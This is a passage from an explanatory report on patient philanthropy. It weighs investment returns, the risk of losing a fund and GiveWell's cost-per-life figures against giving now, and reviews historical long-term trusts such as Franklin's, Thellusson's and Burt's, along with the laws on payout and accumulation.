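Weighting markets by size gives a similar answer. Russia and China together had 6.2% of world share value at the end of 1899, and markets outside the database had another 4.7%. If only Russia and China went to zero, the loss rate for the world portfolio was about 0.05% a year. If the markets outside the database did too, it was about 0.09%. Dickens's range for expropriation, which went up to 0.05%, therefore looks slightly low but of the right order of magnitude.

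If seizures happen at random, a count of three is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.3% a year. But they probably don't happen at random. The Russian losses of 1917 came during a world war and the Chinese losses of 1949 came soon after one, so another such war might bring several seizures at once.

The 5.0% return already includes the losses in Russia and China, so a funder who holds the whole world's shares should include in δ only risks that threaten the fund as a whole. Otherwise, the market losses are counted twice. Ordinary shareholders lost whole markets at only about 0.1% a year, so nine-tenths of the 1% in the worked example must come from dangers to particular funds, such as lawsuits, careless trustees or a hostile government at home. The market record contains almost no evidence about those dangers, because it covers millions of ordinary investors and not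 individual charitable funds.

### What funds earn, and what they should hold

Index returns don't include the cost of running a fund. A cost of one percentage point a year takes 62% of what a fund earning 5% would have had after a century. In the annual survey of American college endowments by NACUBO, an association of university finance officers, and the investment firm Commonfund, endowments earned an average of 6.8% a year after fees over the ten years to June 2024, or about 4% after inflation. They were spending nearly 5% a year, so they could maintain their value after inflation only with new gifts. Ten years is a short period, and a patient fund might do better by buying cheap index funds, but the survey doesn't support assuming a return of 5% after costs and inflation.

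It seems natural that a funder who can wait a century should hold different assets from one who can't. Dickens (2022), in *Should Patient Philanthropists Invest Differently?*, concludes that she barely should. He starts from a formula that the economist Robert Merton published in 1969. In its simplest form, with one risky asset and one safe one, the best share of the fund to put in the risky asset is

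(expected return above the safe asset) / (η × variance of the return).

If shares beat safe assets by an average of 5 percentage points a year and their returns have a standard deviation of 17 points, the formula gives an allocation to shares of about 87% when η is 2. When η is 1, it gives 173%, which means borrowing to buy more shares. The formula does not include δ, so patience affects how fast to spend the money but not what to hold in the meantime.

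Merton's result holds only if each year's return is independent of the last, but shares that have fallen a long way over several years have a slight tendency to recover, which makes them a little safer for someone who can wait. Dickens tested how much this matters with American data from 1872 to 2015 and British data from 1871. He found that a funder with a δ of zero should hold at most 4 percentage points more in shares than one with a δ of 3%, for example 178% of the fund instead of 174%. Uncertainty about the true average return reduces this difference, because a wrong estimate does more damage the longer it compounds. When Dickens allowed for an error of up to two points either way, the difference fell to about 3 points.

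He also considered investments that are hard to sell, which should suit a patient owner. Private equity funds, which buy whole companies, historically earned about 3 percentage points a year more than American shares. But several studies found that an investor could have matched that return by borrowing to buy shares in small, cheap companies. Part of the appeal of private equity may be that its managers choose when to report losses. In 2022, when American shares fell by more than 20%, the average private equity firm reported no change in value.

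Dickens explains why the conventional advice that young people should take more risk doesn't apply directly to charitable funds. A young person with $100,000 in savings and $900,000 of future earnings can put all her savings into shares and still have only 10% of her lifetime wealth at risk. A funder is in a similar position only if she expects later donors to add money to the same cause.

Dickens's comparison covers only patience, and leaves out funders who expect one period to matter most and so want assets that will be worth a lot then. It also treats the risk of seizure as the same for every asset. A fund concerned about seizure has good reason to spread its holdings across legal systems, even though Merton's formula doesn't require it.

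### Do prices reflect expected AI progress?

If investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, interest rates should already be higher. In Ramsey's model, people who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save, so borrowers must pay them more. With η at 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% a year would add 8 percentage points to interest rates. Fear of extinction would also raise rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to argue that low long-term rates are evidence against transformative AI arriving soon. In 2025, the American government could still borrow for 30 years at about 2.5% after inflation, so bond investors evidently did not expect much faster growth or extinction soon.

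In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at how American bond yields moved around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of Ramsey's model, this means investors lowered their forecasts of growth, or came to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. That is an odd response to models that mostly did better than earlier ones, unless investors had expected even more.

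The evidence is weak in both directions. The sample contains few releases and predates the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, and other news moves bond yields every day. The inference also relies on the link between growth and interest rates, which Dickens found to be loose in historical data. Todd found that most forecasters underestimated AI progress, so bond investors plausibly did too. If so, a funder who predicted that progress better could profit. Some of the donors in the 2026 dispute hope to multiply their investments 10 or 100 times.

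Share prices are harder to interpret. By the end of 2025, the American market was more concentrated in its largest companies than at any time in at least 100 years, and technology is its largest industry. High prices for a few technology companies show that investors expect those companies to make large profits, but the economy as a whole could still grow at an ordinary rate. Marsh told the launch audience that he expects American shares to do about as well as the rest of the world's over the next 20 years, because markets must at some point have fully priced in the country's strengths.

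Even a correct forecast of fast growth might not make shareholders rich. Dimson and colleagues found that investors who bought into countries with fast past growth did worse over the long run than those who bought into slower ones. Much of the gain from growth can go to new companies and newly issued shares. The pattern is similar for new technologies. Railways fell from 63% of the American market's value in 1900 to less than 1% now, yet over that period their shares beat the market, as well as the airlines and trucking companies that took their customers. Early investors in the newer industries may have paid too much. A funder who expects AI to succeed still has to ask whether today's prices already reflect that success.

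### One century is a small sample

The record since 1900 contains only four separate 30-year periods and one complete century. World share returns vary by about 17 percentage points from year to year, so even 123 years of data leave the true average uncertain by about 3 points either way. Returns over the next century will also depend on chance. Even if nothing about the world changes and each year is independent, there is about a one in five chance that shares will return less than 3% a year over the next 100 years, and so fall behind an economy that grows at that rate.

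That estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the next century will resemble the last. The twentieth century had two world wars, a depression and several revolutions, but it had no nuclear war between great powers, which might have left no yearbook of returns. It also had no sudden multiplication of growth. If AI raised world growth to 10% a year for a decade while a fund went on earning 5%, the fund would shrink by 37% relative to the economy. If the fund owned the companies responsible for the growth, it might gain far more than that. A funder can't use the historical return on a world index to predict which of these would happen, because the index covers no such period of growth.

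## Records of the cost of doing good, and what funders learn by waiting

GiveWell has one of the longest public records of the cost of doing good. Since 2009 it has estimated what it costs to save a life through the charities it recommends, and its figure has risen about eightfold. Much of that rise comes from better estimates rather than higher costs.

### The cost of saving a life

| Year | Cost per life saved | What the figure covers |
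|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $545 | VillageReach, a vaccine-delivery charity |
| 2011 | $1,600 | Malaria nets |
| 2012 | $2,300 | Malaria nets |
| 2019 | $2,300 | Malaria nets |
| 2020 | $4,500 | Malaria nets, average of that year's grants |
| 2021 | $5,500 | Malaria nets, average of that year's grants |
| 2022–2024 | $5,500 | Malaria nets, average of three years' grants |
| 2026 | $4,100 | Malaria nets, one grant in the Democratic Republic of the Congo |

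After adjusting for American inflation, the cost for nets roughly doubled between 2012 and 2021, a rise of about 8% a year. From 2012 to 2026 it rose by less than 2% a year. If investments return 5% a year, the first rate is a reason to give at once and the second is a reason to wait, so it matters what caused the changes in cost.

The 2009 figure was a mistake. GiveWell reexamined VillageReach in 2011 and decided that nets had been the better choice, even at $1,600 a life. The figure rose to $2,300 after a check of GiveWell's work on nets revealed a problem. The near-doubling between 2019 and 2020 is also too sudden to be a change in the actual cost of saving a life, and 2020 is the first year for which GiveWell calculated the effect of each grant separately.

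GiveWell (2021) explained the 2020 figure step by step, using nets in Guinea. For $4,500, the Against Malaria Foundation can deliver about 1,000 nets. People use 79% of them, and each net in use covers 1.8 people, so the gift protects about 1,430 people. Without the nets, around 12 of them would die each year from any cause. The nets prevent 0.6 of those deaths a year for 2.1 years, or 1.3 deaths in all. Other funders move some of their money elsewhere in response, which reduces the total to one death prevented.

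The real cost of saving a life with bed nets rises if nets become more expensive, if mosquitoes evolve resistance to the insecticide, or if fewer children are dying of malaria. The price of a delivered net has risen from about $4.50 to $6 since 2020, not much faster than general inflation. The cost per life depends more on where the nets go. GiveWell expects its largest grant ever, $276 million, to prevent 67,000 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (*Against Malaria Foundation*, 2026). That is only about $4,100 per life, because malaria kills 0.88% of the country's young children every year, compared with 0.25% in Zambia.

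The other changes come from revisions to GiveWell's spreadsheets. Between two versions of its 2017 model, GiveWell (2017) raised its rating of the Against Malaria Foundation from 4 to 6 times as good as giving cash, and that of Malaria Consortium, which provides preventive medicine, from 3.4 to 6.6 times. It had changed how it allowed for other funders and let its staff revise their assumptions. GiveWell's 2023 list of changes includes both corrected errors and new data on net prices and insecticide resistance. GiveWell doesn't apply such revisions to old grants, so nobody has a consistent series of estimates over time.

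Corrections tend to make charities look worse, partly because an evaluator that picks the charity with the most favorable estimate has probably picked one whose estimate is too favorable. Closer study then lowers it. Small problems also add up, such as families fishing with bed nets or selling them. A donor who reads each correction as a rise in cost will think that opportunities are disappearing faster than they are.

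Since 2022 the published costs have mostly fallen. In July 2023, GiveWell (2021) estimated that saving a life cost $5,000 with malaria medicine and $4,000 with vitamin A supplements, based on grants made in 2022. With grants from 2023 and 2024 included, GiveWell (2021) now estimates $4,000 and $3,500. It still thinks its programmes have probably become less cost-effective over time, and it expects this to continue as donors fill the best funding gaps.

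### What the last dollar buys

A donor's gift pays for the last grants that a funder makes, and those do less good per dollar than the average grant. GiveWell's funding threshold is therefore a better guide to timing than its average cost per life saved. GiveWell rates every programme against giving cash to someone who lives on $2.15 a day, so a grant rated 6x does six times as much good per dollar as giving cash.

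GiveWell's threshold was 8x in 2021, about 6x at the start of 2022, 10x from that summer, 8x in 2025 and 6x by May 2026. It moves mainly with the money available. *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains that GiveWell can accept weaker grants when it expects more donations. Since the summer of 2022, the cost of doing good at the threshold has risen by about 15% a year, faster than ordinary investments grow, but it is about the same as it was at the start of that year.

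The average grant can be much more cost-effective than the last one funded. GiveWell (2026) estimated that its 2025 grants averaged 16x, twice the threshold. The grant for nets in the Congo is also rated 16x, so a programme rated 6x with similar benefits would cost about $11,000 per life saved.

The largest recent change came from Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025. As explained in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), it raised its commitment for the year from $175 million to $1 billion and halved its threshold for global health, to roughly 4.5x in GiveWell's units. It expects other donors to give much more in the coming years, so it wants to save lives now, before they take the cheapest opportunities. It warns that this forecast depends on very volatile assets and may prove wrong.

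If Coefficient Giving has spread its spending well over time, a dollar invested for later does about as much good as a dollar given now, so small donors have less reason to hurry than Coefficient Giving's announcement suggests. Bouchard asks how anyone could know whether the Against Malaria Foundation has too much money today or too little. Nobody can know exactly, but the right way to judge is to compare today's threshold with the one expected in ten years, after accounting for investment returns.

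### When poor people get richer

The simplest model of cost growth concerns gifts of cash. If η is 1, a gift s to someone with income y adds ln(1 + s/y) to her welfare, which is close to s/y when the gift is small. If her income grows at g, a dollar given to her a year later does less good by a factor of 1 + g. The donor's fund has meanwhile grown by r. Waiting t years therefore multiplies the good done by about

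((1 + r)/(1 + g))^t,

so before any risk of loss, waiting wins as long as r is greater than g.

The 10th percentile of world income has grown by about 2.6% a year over the past 35 years. Giving $10 today to someone who lives on $785 a year ($2.15 a day) raises her income by 1.3%. If incomes keep growing at 2.6%, a person at the same percentile in 50 years would have about $2,830. The $10, invested at 5%, would have become $115, enough to raise that income by 4%, so the gift would do about three times as much good. A 1% yearly chance of losing the fund cuts this to 1.9 times. If the fund also earns only the projected 4.2% and loses one point of that to costs, waiting does about 20% less good than giving today.

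The 2.6% is measured for whoever is poorest at each date, not for the same families over time, which suits a funder who has not yet chosen her recipients. Individual countries have done much better and much worse. Income per head grew by more than 6% a year in South Korea for several decades after 1960 and in Ethiopia for about 15 years before 2020. A fund earning 5% and reserved for either country would have grown more slowly than incomes there. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, income per head has barely grown since the mid-2010s.

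David T, the commenter who cited the tin roofs, pointed out under Bouchard's post that even Burkina Faso's economy has at times grown about as fast as American shares. He appears to mean total output, and the population was growing by nearly 3% a year, so income per head rose much more slowly. In the same discussion, groundsloth argued that patient giving needs only one large region to stay poor, which bad government makes likely. This is a strong reply to anyone who relies on average growth, but it is a grim bet, and waiting helps only if the money can still reach people in a badly governed country.

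### Bouchard's calculation

Waiting is harder to justify when the donor wants to save lives than when she wants to hand out cash. Bouchard returns to the donor whose $10 billion becomes $8.68 trillion after a century at 7%. At $5,500 a life, she can save about 1,818,000 people now. By 2126 the poorest countries may be as rich as the United States is today, and saving a life there may cost $7.5 million, the American figure. If she waited until then, she would save about 1,157,000 people, 36% fewer.

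The arithmetic is right, but the 7% return is too high. The $7.5 million is in today's money, so the return has to be after inflation, and on that basis even American shares have earned slightly less than 7% a year since 1900. At 5%, roughly the world average, the $10 billion grows to $1.3 trillion and saves about 175,000 people, 90% fewer than giving the money now would.

The break-even cost per life, at which waiting does as well as giving now, is $5,500 multiplied by the fund's growth. This is $4.8 million at 7% and $723,000 at 5%. A 1% yearly risk of losing everything lowers the 5% figure to about $265,000.

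The $5,500 cost of saving a life also needs changing. Bouchard's $10 billion is about 24 times what GiveWell granted in 2025, so the donor could not spend it quickly at that price. At $11,000 a life, she would save about 909,000 people now, and the break-even cost at 5% would double to about $1.4 million.

Whether saving a life will cost that much depends on how the cost rises with income. Bouchard's figures imply that the cost grows by 7.5% a year for a century, much faster than incomes would. Americans are roughly 35 times as rich as people in a typical low-income country, after adjusting for prices, but saving a life in the United States costs about 1,360 times as much. Between those two points the cost rises with roughly the square of income, because rich countries have already prevented the deaths that are cheap to prevent. If that pattern holds, the cost grows about twice as fast as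 income, and a fund earning 5% a year breaks even if the incomes of the poorest grow by about 2.5% a year. Their incomes grew at almost exactly that rate over the past 35 years, so investing and spending now would do nearly equal good, before accounting for any risk of loss.

This probably overstates somewhat how much a donor loses by waiting. The $7.5 million is close to what the American government will pay to save one more life, and a charity evaluator working in a rich country would look for the cheapest ways to save lives. If malaria is gone and medicine is expensive, the donor of 2126 might also do more good by giving people cash, and then whether waiting was better depends only on whether r exceeds g. But Bouchard is right that a donor who cares specifically about child deaths that are cheap to prevent shouldn't wait a century to prevent them.

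### A year of holding back

GiveWell tried waiting on a small scale in 2021. That November, it expected to raise up to $560 million for the year and to find only about $400 million of grants at 8x or better (GiveWell 2021). It could have given the rest to GiveDirectly, which hands out cash and which it then rated at 1x. Instead, it decided to spend about $50 million on grants between 5x and 8x and to keep about $110 million until it found better ones. GiveDirectly (2021) objected that a pandemic that had pushed 150 million people into extreme poverty was an odd time to hold money back.

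Events mostly favoured GiveWell. By July 2022, GiveWell (2022) expected to find up to $750 million of grants at 6x or better that year, and falling markets had reduced the donations it expected. It raised its threshold to 10x. So a dollar that waited a few months could go to a grant at least ten times as good as GiveDirectly looked in 2021. (GiveWell had miscalculated its budget and kept back much less than the planned $110 million.)

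The gain from waiting looks smaller now, because GiveWell has raised its estimate of the cost-effectiveness of GiveDirectly's main programme three- to fourfold, after new evidence on how cash affects local economies, spending and child deaths (GiveDirectly, 2024). By that estimate, a dollar given to GiveDirectly in 2021 did 30–40% as much good as a dollar spent at 10x, rather than 10%. Waiting still did more good, but the case against it was stronger than anyone could show at the time.

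GiveWell found these better options through research, not just by letting time pass. It had 8 researchers in 2017 and 22 in 2021, and it grew from 38 to 79 in the two years to mid-2026. Outside donors who waited benefited from that work without paying for it, but someone else had to fund it.

### The Founders Pledge estimate

The most systematic attempt to put a value on waiting is Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020). Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs who have promised to give part of their wealth to charity, and it wanted to know whether to set up a long-term fund for them, which it later did. Its model donor, Mary, has $1 million, cares equally about people whenever they live, and accepts a high risk of failure for a chance of doing a lot of good. She can give now or hold index funds for ten years. The model multiplies the good she would do today by three factors:

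- the growth of her investments;
- persistence, meaning how far the money will still reach high-impact charities;
- the cost-effectiveness of the best opportunities in ten years compared with today's.

Founders Pledge found a 70% chance that Mary does more good by waiting. She does nine times as much good on average, with a 90% range of 0.1 to almost 40 times. For a donor who wants to help people alive today, waiting does more good only half the time, and 2.1 times as much on average. For one who wants to reduce animal suffering, waiting does more good 60% of the time, and 4.2 times as much on average.

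A log-normal distribution with the same 90% range has a median of about 2 and an average of about 10. In a typical case, then, Mary roughly doubles her impact, which is about what a decade of share returns gives before inflation. The average is higher because there is a small chance that someone discovers far better ways to help. Many of the experts Founders Pledge surveyed thought there was a meaningful chance of a more than tenfold improvement within ten years, mainly because research on how to help the distant future was so new. Founders Pledge concluded that such learning was the most important reason to wait and also the least certain. Its experts disagreed, and it thought it plausible that an influx of new donors would outweigh the gains from learning.

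An average ratio can also mislead. Suppose Mary thinks it equally likely that gifts in ten years will do ten times as much good as today's or a tenth as much. The average ratio of later to now is about 5, but so is the average ratio of now to later, so she could use an average to argue for either waiting or giving now. The ninefold figure is a good guide only if Mary is fairly sure how much good a gift does today, and in a field this new she isn't. The 70% figure doesn't have this problem, so it is safer to use.

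Founders Pledge adds that waiting keeps other choices open. If the ratio for ten years were below 1, waiting five or thirty years might still beat giving now. Mary could also hold her money for a rare, excellent opportunity. Founders Pledge thinks she should stop waiting when learning slows permanently, when expected returns fall substantially, or when such an opportunity appears. It thought learning had already slowed in work that helps people alive today, and warned that its advice is less valid for budgets above $100 million.

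### Learning that happens anyway

Founders Pledge uses the term exogenous learning for what Mary learns whether or not she gives, because scientists publish, other funders try things, and evaluators improve. This is a reason to wait. Endogenous learning happens only because she gives, for instance when she funds a trial, so it is a reason to give at least something early.

GiveWell's ratings give a rough idea of the pace of exogenous learning in global health. In 2015 it rated three charities at 5 to 10 times as good as cash transfers, and in 2025 its grants averaged 16 times. That is about a doubling in ten years, or 7–8% a year. Revisions like those of 2017 account for part of the increase, and there is no sign of the tenfold jump that Founders Pledge's experts thought possible in newer fields.

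Much of this knowledge exists only because people gave. The trials that raised GiveWell's estimate of the value of cash transfers could not have run unless someone funded the transfers. Before making the Congo grant, GiveWell used a 2023–24 household survey to check that earlier net campaigns there had reduced malaria and child deaths about as much as predicted. It could not have done so if donors had waited to fund those campaigns. Giving also teaches a donor things she can't learn from journals, such as which grantees keep their word and which of her own judgements turn out badly.

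The same research can therefore be exogenous for one donor and endogenous for donors as a whole. Mary can learn from GiveWell and Coefficient Giving if she waits while they keep spending, but there would be much less to learn if all of them waited. A small donor can reasonably hold most of her money and put a little into trials, but a funder that supplies most of the money in its field has to pay for most of its own learning.

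### Benefits that grow after an early gift

Some gifts also produce benefits for decades. A child who avoids malaria may earn more as an adult, and a child who stays at school probably will. The returns can look much higher than those on shares but, as with the cash gifts that Christiano discussed, they don't keep compounding at that rate. If schooling yields 10% a year in extra earnings and the family invests a fifth of that, the gain grows by only 2% a year. A donor who waits misses the chance to help this year's pupils, who lose out even if more children benefit in the end.

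One reader of the study's forum version objected that the model left out the untapped potential of poor people. Hoeijmakers (2020), in *Investing to Give*, replied that the model includes most such knock-on benefits. It excludes investment-like gifts of the kind Cotton-Barratt described, such as persuading other people to invest for charity. Founders Pledge thought such gifts might match or beat the market, especially in animal welfare, because they benefit from new knowledge as a fund does.

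The case for spending now is clearest for new and growing organisations. A dollar invested at 5% a year grows to $1.63 in ten years, so a dollar spent on an organisation today has to add at least that much equally good giving by then to beat the market. Suppose that 40 more researchers cost an evaluator $10 million a year and make $1 billion of yearly grants 5% more effective. That adds the equivalent of $50 million a year, far more than the $10 million would earn in an index fund. The gain depends on the $1 billion arriving, so Coefficient Giving ties its spending on capacity to its forecast of future donors. Charities need years to hire staff and enter new regions, so they may be unable to use money well if it arrives all at once after a long wait.

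Early money can also be wasted on a cause that isn't ready for it. In the discussion of Bouchard's post, Jason imagined a donor with $1 million for a cause that almost nobody else supports. The money would pay for a few years of research and some students, and then the field would collapse. If she invested it at 5% for 50 years instead, she would have $11.5 million, perhaps enough to keep the field going until others joined. Bouchard's charge of free-riding is fair when someone has to do the early work, but it is weaker when the donor is waiting out an obstacle her money can't remove, such as a hostile generation of voters.

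## Histories of funds told to accumulate

A donor who wants to wait fifty years or more has to rely on other people to invest the money well, keep it out of court and hand it over when the time comes. Market returns can't show how often they succeed, but several rich men have tried this, and the outcomes are known.

| Fund | How long it was meant to grow | How long it grew | Real yearly return | What stopped or shrank it |
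|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin, Boston | 200 years from 1790 | 200 years | about 2.9% | A 5% cap on loan interest, idle money |
| Franklin, Philadelphia | 200 years from 1790 | 200 years | about 2.5% | The same cap, defaults, neglect and graft |
| Thellusson, England | Until nine descendants had died | 59 years | about 0% | Lawsuits and poor management |
| Holdeen, Pennsylvania | 500 to 1,000 years | about 35 years | no long record | A court ruling |
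| Burt, Michigan | Until 21 years after the last grandchild's death | 92 years | about −1.5% | Payments, settlements and weak returns |

Thellusson and Burt left their money to descendants rather than charity, but their trustees had the same job as the trustees of a patient charitable fund.

### Loans to young tradesmen

When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 (about $4,400) each to Boston and Philadelphia. According to HistoryNet, the cities had to lend the money at 5% a year to married men under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship, wanted to start a business, and had two people to guarantee the loan. Franklin calculated that each £1,000 would grow to £131,000 in a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and keep lending the other £31,000 for a second century, by which time he expected it to reach £4,061,000. About a quarter of that would go to the city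 and the rest to the state.

In 1990 Franklin's funds held more than $4.6 million in Boston and $2.3 million in Philadelphia, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans*. *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (Woltman, 1990) gives only about $520,000 for Philadelphia. That is probably the city's own share, since Franklin's formula gave the city 26%, and 26% of $2 million is $520,000.

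Franklin expected each city to end up with £4,061,000, about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day. Boston got a quarter of that and Philadelphia an eighth. In yearly terms his forecast was not far off, though the Christian Science Monitor calls it wildly optimistic. If each city took out three-quarters of its fund after the first century, as he had asked, Boston earned about 4.3% a year over the 200 years and Philadelphia about 3.9%, against the 5% he had assumed. American consumer prices rose about fifteenfold over the same period, or 1.4% a year, which leaves real returns of 2.9% and 2.5%.

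Both cities lost money to defaults, neglect, missing records and graft. As factories replaced apprenticeships, fewer young men qualified for loans, and Boston's managers moved much of the money to a life insurance company. But Franklin's own terms probably cost more than any of these problems. Even if every borrower had repaid on time, loans at 5% would have earned only 3.6% a year after inflation, 1.4 percentage points less than shares around the world have returned since 1900. Mismanagement and idle money cost Boston about 0.7 points a year. The comparison with shares is a little unfair to Franklin, because his loans helped tradesmen while the money grew.

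Franklin set the dates in advance, so the cities spent the money after 200 years, whether or not 1990 was a good time to do so. Boston gave everything to the technical college that the first century's money had founded. Philadelphia paid for job training for high school graduates. Snopes' *Did Ben Franklin Leave $2,000 Each to Boston and Philadelphia?* reports that Pennsylvania divided much of its share among community foundations. The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin's Donor Story* mentions a gift of $850,000 to the museum. These were reasonable uses, but a donor could have found similar ones in 1890 or 1950.

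### The will that changed English law

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant and banker, died in 1797 and left about £100,000 to his wife and children. The rest, worth roughly £700,000, had to accumulate until nine of his male descendants had all died. Trustees would then divide it among the senior male heirs of his three sons.

The English rule against perpetuities already limited how long people could control property after death, usually to 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the gift took effect. Thellusson stayed within the rule by tying the length of his trust to the lifetimes of living people, and the House of Lords finally upheld the will in 1805.

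At 5% a year, Thellusson's £700,000 would have grown to about £12 million by 1856, when the last of the nine died. Members of Parliament feared that one family would grow rich enough to rival the state, so in 1800 they passed the Accumulations Act, which in most cases barred a will from accumulating income for more than 21 years. The Act came too late to affect Thellusson's trust. His family fought over the will at the start and over who should inherit at the end. By the time the Lords settled the inheritance dispute in 1859, legal costs and poor management had used up nearly all the growth. The heirs received little more than Thellusson had left, and because prices in the 1850s were close to their 1797 level, the real return was about zero.

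### A thousand years in Pennsylvania and ninety-two in Michigan

From the 1940s, Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer and businessman, put about $2.8 million into trusts that would accumulate for 500 to 1,000 years. The money would then fund the government of Pennsylvania, so that nobody there would need to pay state taxes. In the meantime, the Unitarian church would get a small part of the income. At a real return of 4%, $2.8 million becomes about $920 trillion in 500 years, eight times the world's present yearly output.

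Holdeen died in 1967, and a dispute over the income reached the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania. In 1979 the judges ruled that accumulating for so long was unreasonable. The church has received the income since then and has spent much of it on work in India. Trammell, as Gwern quotes him, counts Franklin's trusts as a partial success and Holdeen's as a "comical failure". Holdeen's trusts did fail to accumulate, but they didn't lose the money, and the court sent the income to a charity Holdeen had chosen.

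A fund can avoid this kind of attention by staying tiny. A commenter on a proposal by Founders Pledge (2020) mentioned the 2492 Club, about a dozen people who each put less than $25 into a mutual fund account in the 1990s. The account is supposed to pay out to Oxfam America in 2492. The members hoped for more than $26 million in 1992 dollars, which requires a real return of about 2.3% a year for 500 years.

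Wellington Burt, a lumber baron from Saginaw, Michigan, died in 1919. He made his family wait for most of his fortune until 21 years after the death of the last surviving grandchild born in his lifetime, about the longest delay the rule against perpetuities allows. That grandchild died in 1989, and in 2011 twelve descendants shared about $100 million. Gwern estimates that the estate had been worth about $400 million in 2011 dollars. If so, the trust lost three-quarters of its real value, or 1.5% a year, while the American economy grew greatly.

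Overly cautious investing can't explain that loss. Even US Treasury bills, which earn almost nothing after inflation, would have turned $400 million into about $630 million. Gwern calls the payments and legal defeats minor, but either annuities, settlements, taxes and fees took far more than he thinks, or the estate was never worth $400 million. Burt's trust lost its value slowly, without a seizure or scandal, and its beneficiaries had little power to intervene before 2010.

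### What the law allows now

The Conversation's *Dead billionaires whose foundations are thriving today can thank Henry VIII* explains that a charitable fund may exist forever because charities are exempt from the rule against perpetuities. By 2022, 40 American states had also ended or loosened the rule for private trusts. Separate rules, which vary by country, govern how much of its income a charity may save.

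In England and Wales, a 2009 law removed the limits on accumulation for most new private trusts, which can now save their income for up to 125 years. It kept a limit for charitable trusts, which can generally accumulate income for only 21 years, or for the donor's lifetime if the trust's terms say so. After that they must spend the income on their purpose, unless a court or the regulator, the Charity Commission, allows them to accumulate for longer.

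The British limit is weaker than it looks because it covers income but not growth in the value of investments. A trust that holds shares in companies that reinvest their profits can keep most of its return as capital. Britain also sets no minimum payout. Keidan argues in *Five percent or more* that foundations everywhere should give away at least 5% of their assets a year, and complains that British foundations stubbornly oppose such proposals.

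American law sets a minimum payout for private foundations, which usually get their money from one person or family. Since 1981, a foundation has had to pay out about 5% of the average value of its investments each year, and the cost of running its grant programmes counts towards the total. A foundation that falls short owes a penalty tax of 30% on the missing amount. Many foundations treat the minimum as the target. Fortune's *Philanthropy's best kept secret* (2026) cites a survey in which a meaningful share of foundations worked out what 5% came to and paid only that. When the MacArthur Foundation raised its rate to 6% in 2025, and ended up paying 7.1%, the decision was unusual enough to make news.

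Some American laws instead discourage spending. Since 2006, about a dozen states have adopted laws that presume it imprudent to spend more than 7% of an endowment in a year, and foundations in those states have spent more slowly.

Donor-advised funds have no payout requirement, so the money can stay invested for decades. In 2026 *Asterisk* published *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion between the political theorist Rob Reich and Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving. It includes the charge that advisers are marketing these accounts to newly rich employees of the AI company Anthropic as a place to leave money until they have a plan. It also includes the point that the organisation holding the account earns fees for as long as the money stays there. Most donors don't wait long, and Bridgespan (2024) gives a median payout rate of 9% a year. A private foundation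 can meet its 5% payout requirement by giving to a donor-advised fund, which then has no deadline for spending the money.

A 2017 law taxed the investment income of the richest private American colleges at 1.4%. In 2025 Congress kept that rate for colleges with endowments of $500,000 to $750,000 per student and raised it to 4% above $750,000 and 8% above $2 million. The new rates apply to tax years that begin after 2025, and colleges with fewer than 3,000 tuition-paying students are exempt. An endowment that earns 7.5% a year before inflation and pays the 8% tax on all those earnings would have a little over 40% less money after a century than if it were untaxed. It can reduce the bill by not selling shares that have gained value.

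For a patient funder, the tax on college endowments matters more as a precedent than for its cost, because colleges are politically powerful and were taxed anyway, at rates that rise with wealth per student. The House of Representatives also voted to tax private foundations at rates rising to 10% for those with at least $5 billion, but the Senate dropped the idea. A tax rate that rises with size lowers r, the after-tax return, as a fund grows, while simple models of patient giving assume that r doesn't fall with size.

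### The democratic objection

The usual defence of these limits is that taxpayers help pay for charitable funds and should see the benefits. Galle (2021), in *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, points out that the people paying for the tax breaks now may never benefit from them. Galle also finds that overhead rises by about 12% once a foundation's last living donor dies, apparently because nobody with a personal stake is watching the managers. Any fund designed to outlive its founder would face this extra overhead, and Burt's trust may be an example.

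Other critics worry about foundations' power. McKey's *A New Age of Trillionaire Philanthropy Is Coming. Democracies Should Be Wary* (2025) draws on Reich's work to argue that permanent, untaxed foundations are a problem for democracies because voters have no say in what they do. One defence of foundations is that they can run long experiments that companies and elected officials avoid, and governments can adopt the successful ones. Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines* replies that this defence applies better to foundations that spend everything by a set date than to permanent ones. It applies even less to a patient fund, since money held in an index fund pays for no experiments.

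The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the freedom that rich donors have to set priorities. *Billionaire philanthropy* (Jacobine 2024) reproduces his summary, in which he compares today's donors with Roman philanthropists who turned to Christian causes and with American industrialists of the late nineteenth century. He argues that donors rarely question the systems that made them rich, and that they apply the methods of their own industries to problems that need different ones. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that Thorstad was explaining away his opponents' views instead of arguing against them. Another commenter, Jason, thought it fair to treat a billionaire's position as a conflict of interest, as one would with a politician. Thorstad was writing about donors in general, but a long wait makes the problem worse, because a dead donor can't respond to criticism and critics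 can't change the instructions the donor left.

Thorstad also claims, and Bouchard repeats, that patient philanthropy is illegal in most Western democracies. That is too strong for Britain and the United States. A trust required to save all its income for a century would probably fail in court in either country, but a donor-advised fund or a British trust that holds growing shares can get close to the same result. Bouchard adds that patient giving works only when investments grow faster than the economy, a condition that the economist Thomas Piketty identifies as a cause of rising inequality. Bouchard is almost certain that patient foundations, if they stay legal, will eventually contribute to oligarchy or authoritarian rule.

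A patient funder can reply that the future people she wants to help cannot vote, while elected politicians answer to people alive now. If people alive now care too little about their descendants, as Trammell believes, they will also vote for rules that set payouts too high. *A New Fund Wants to Embrace "Patient Philanthropy"* (Rojc 2021) criticizes such funds but agrees that philanthropy can work over long periods without following political whims.

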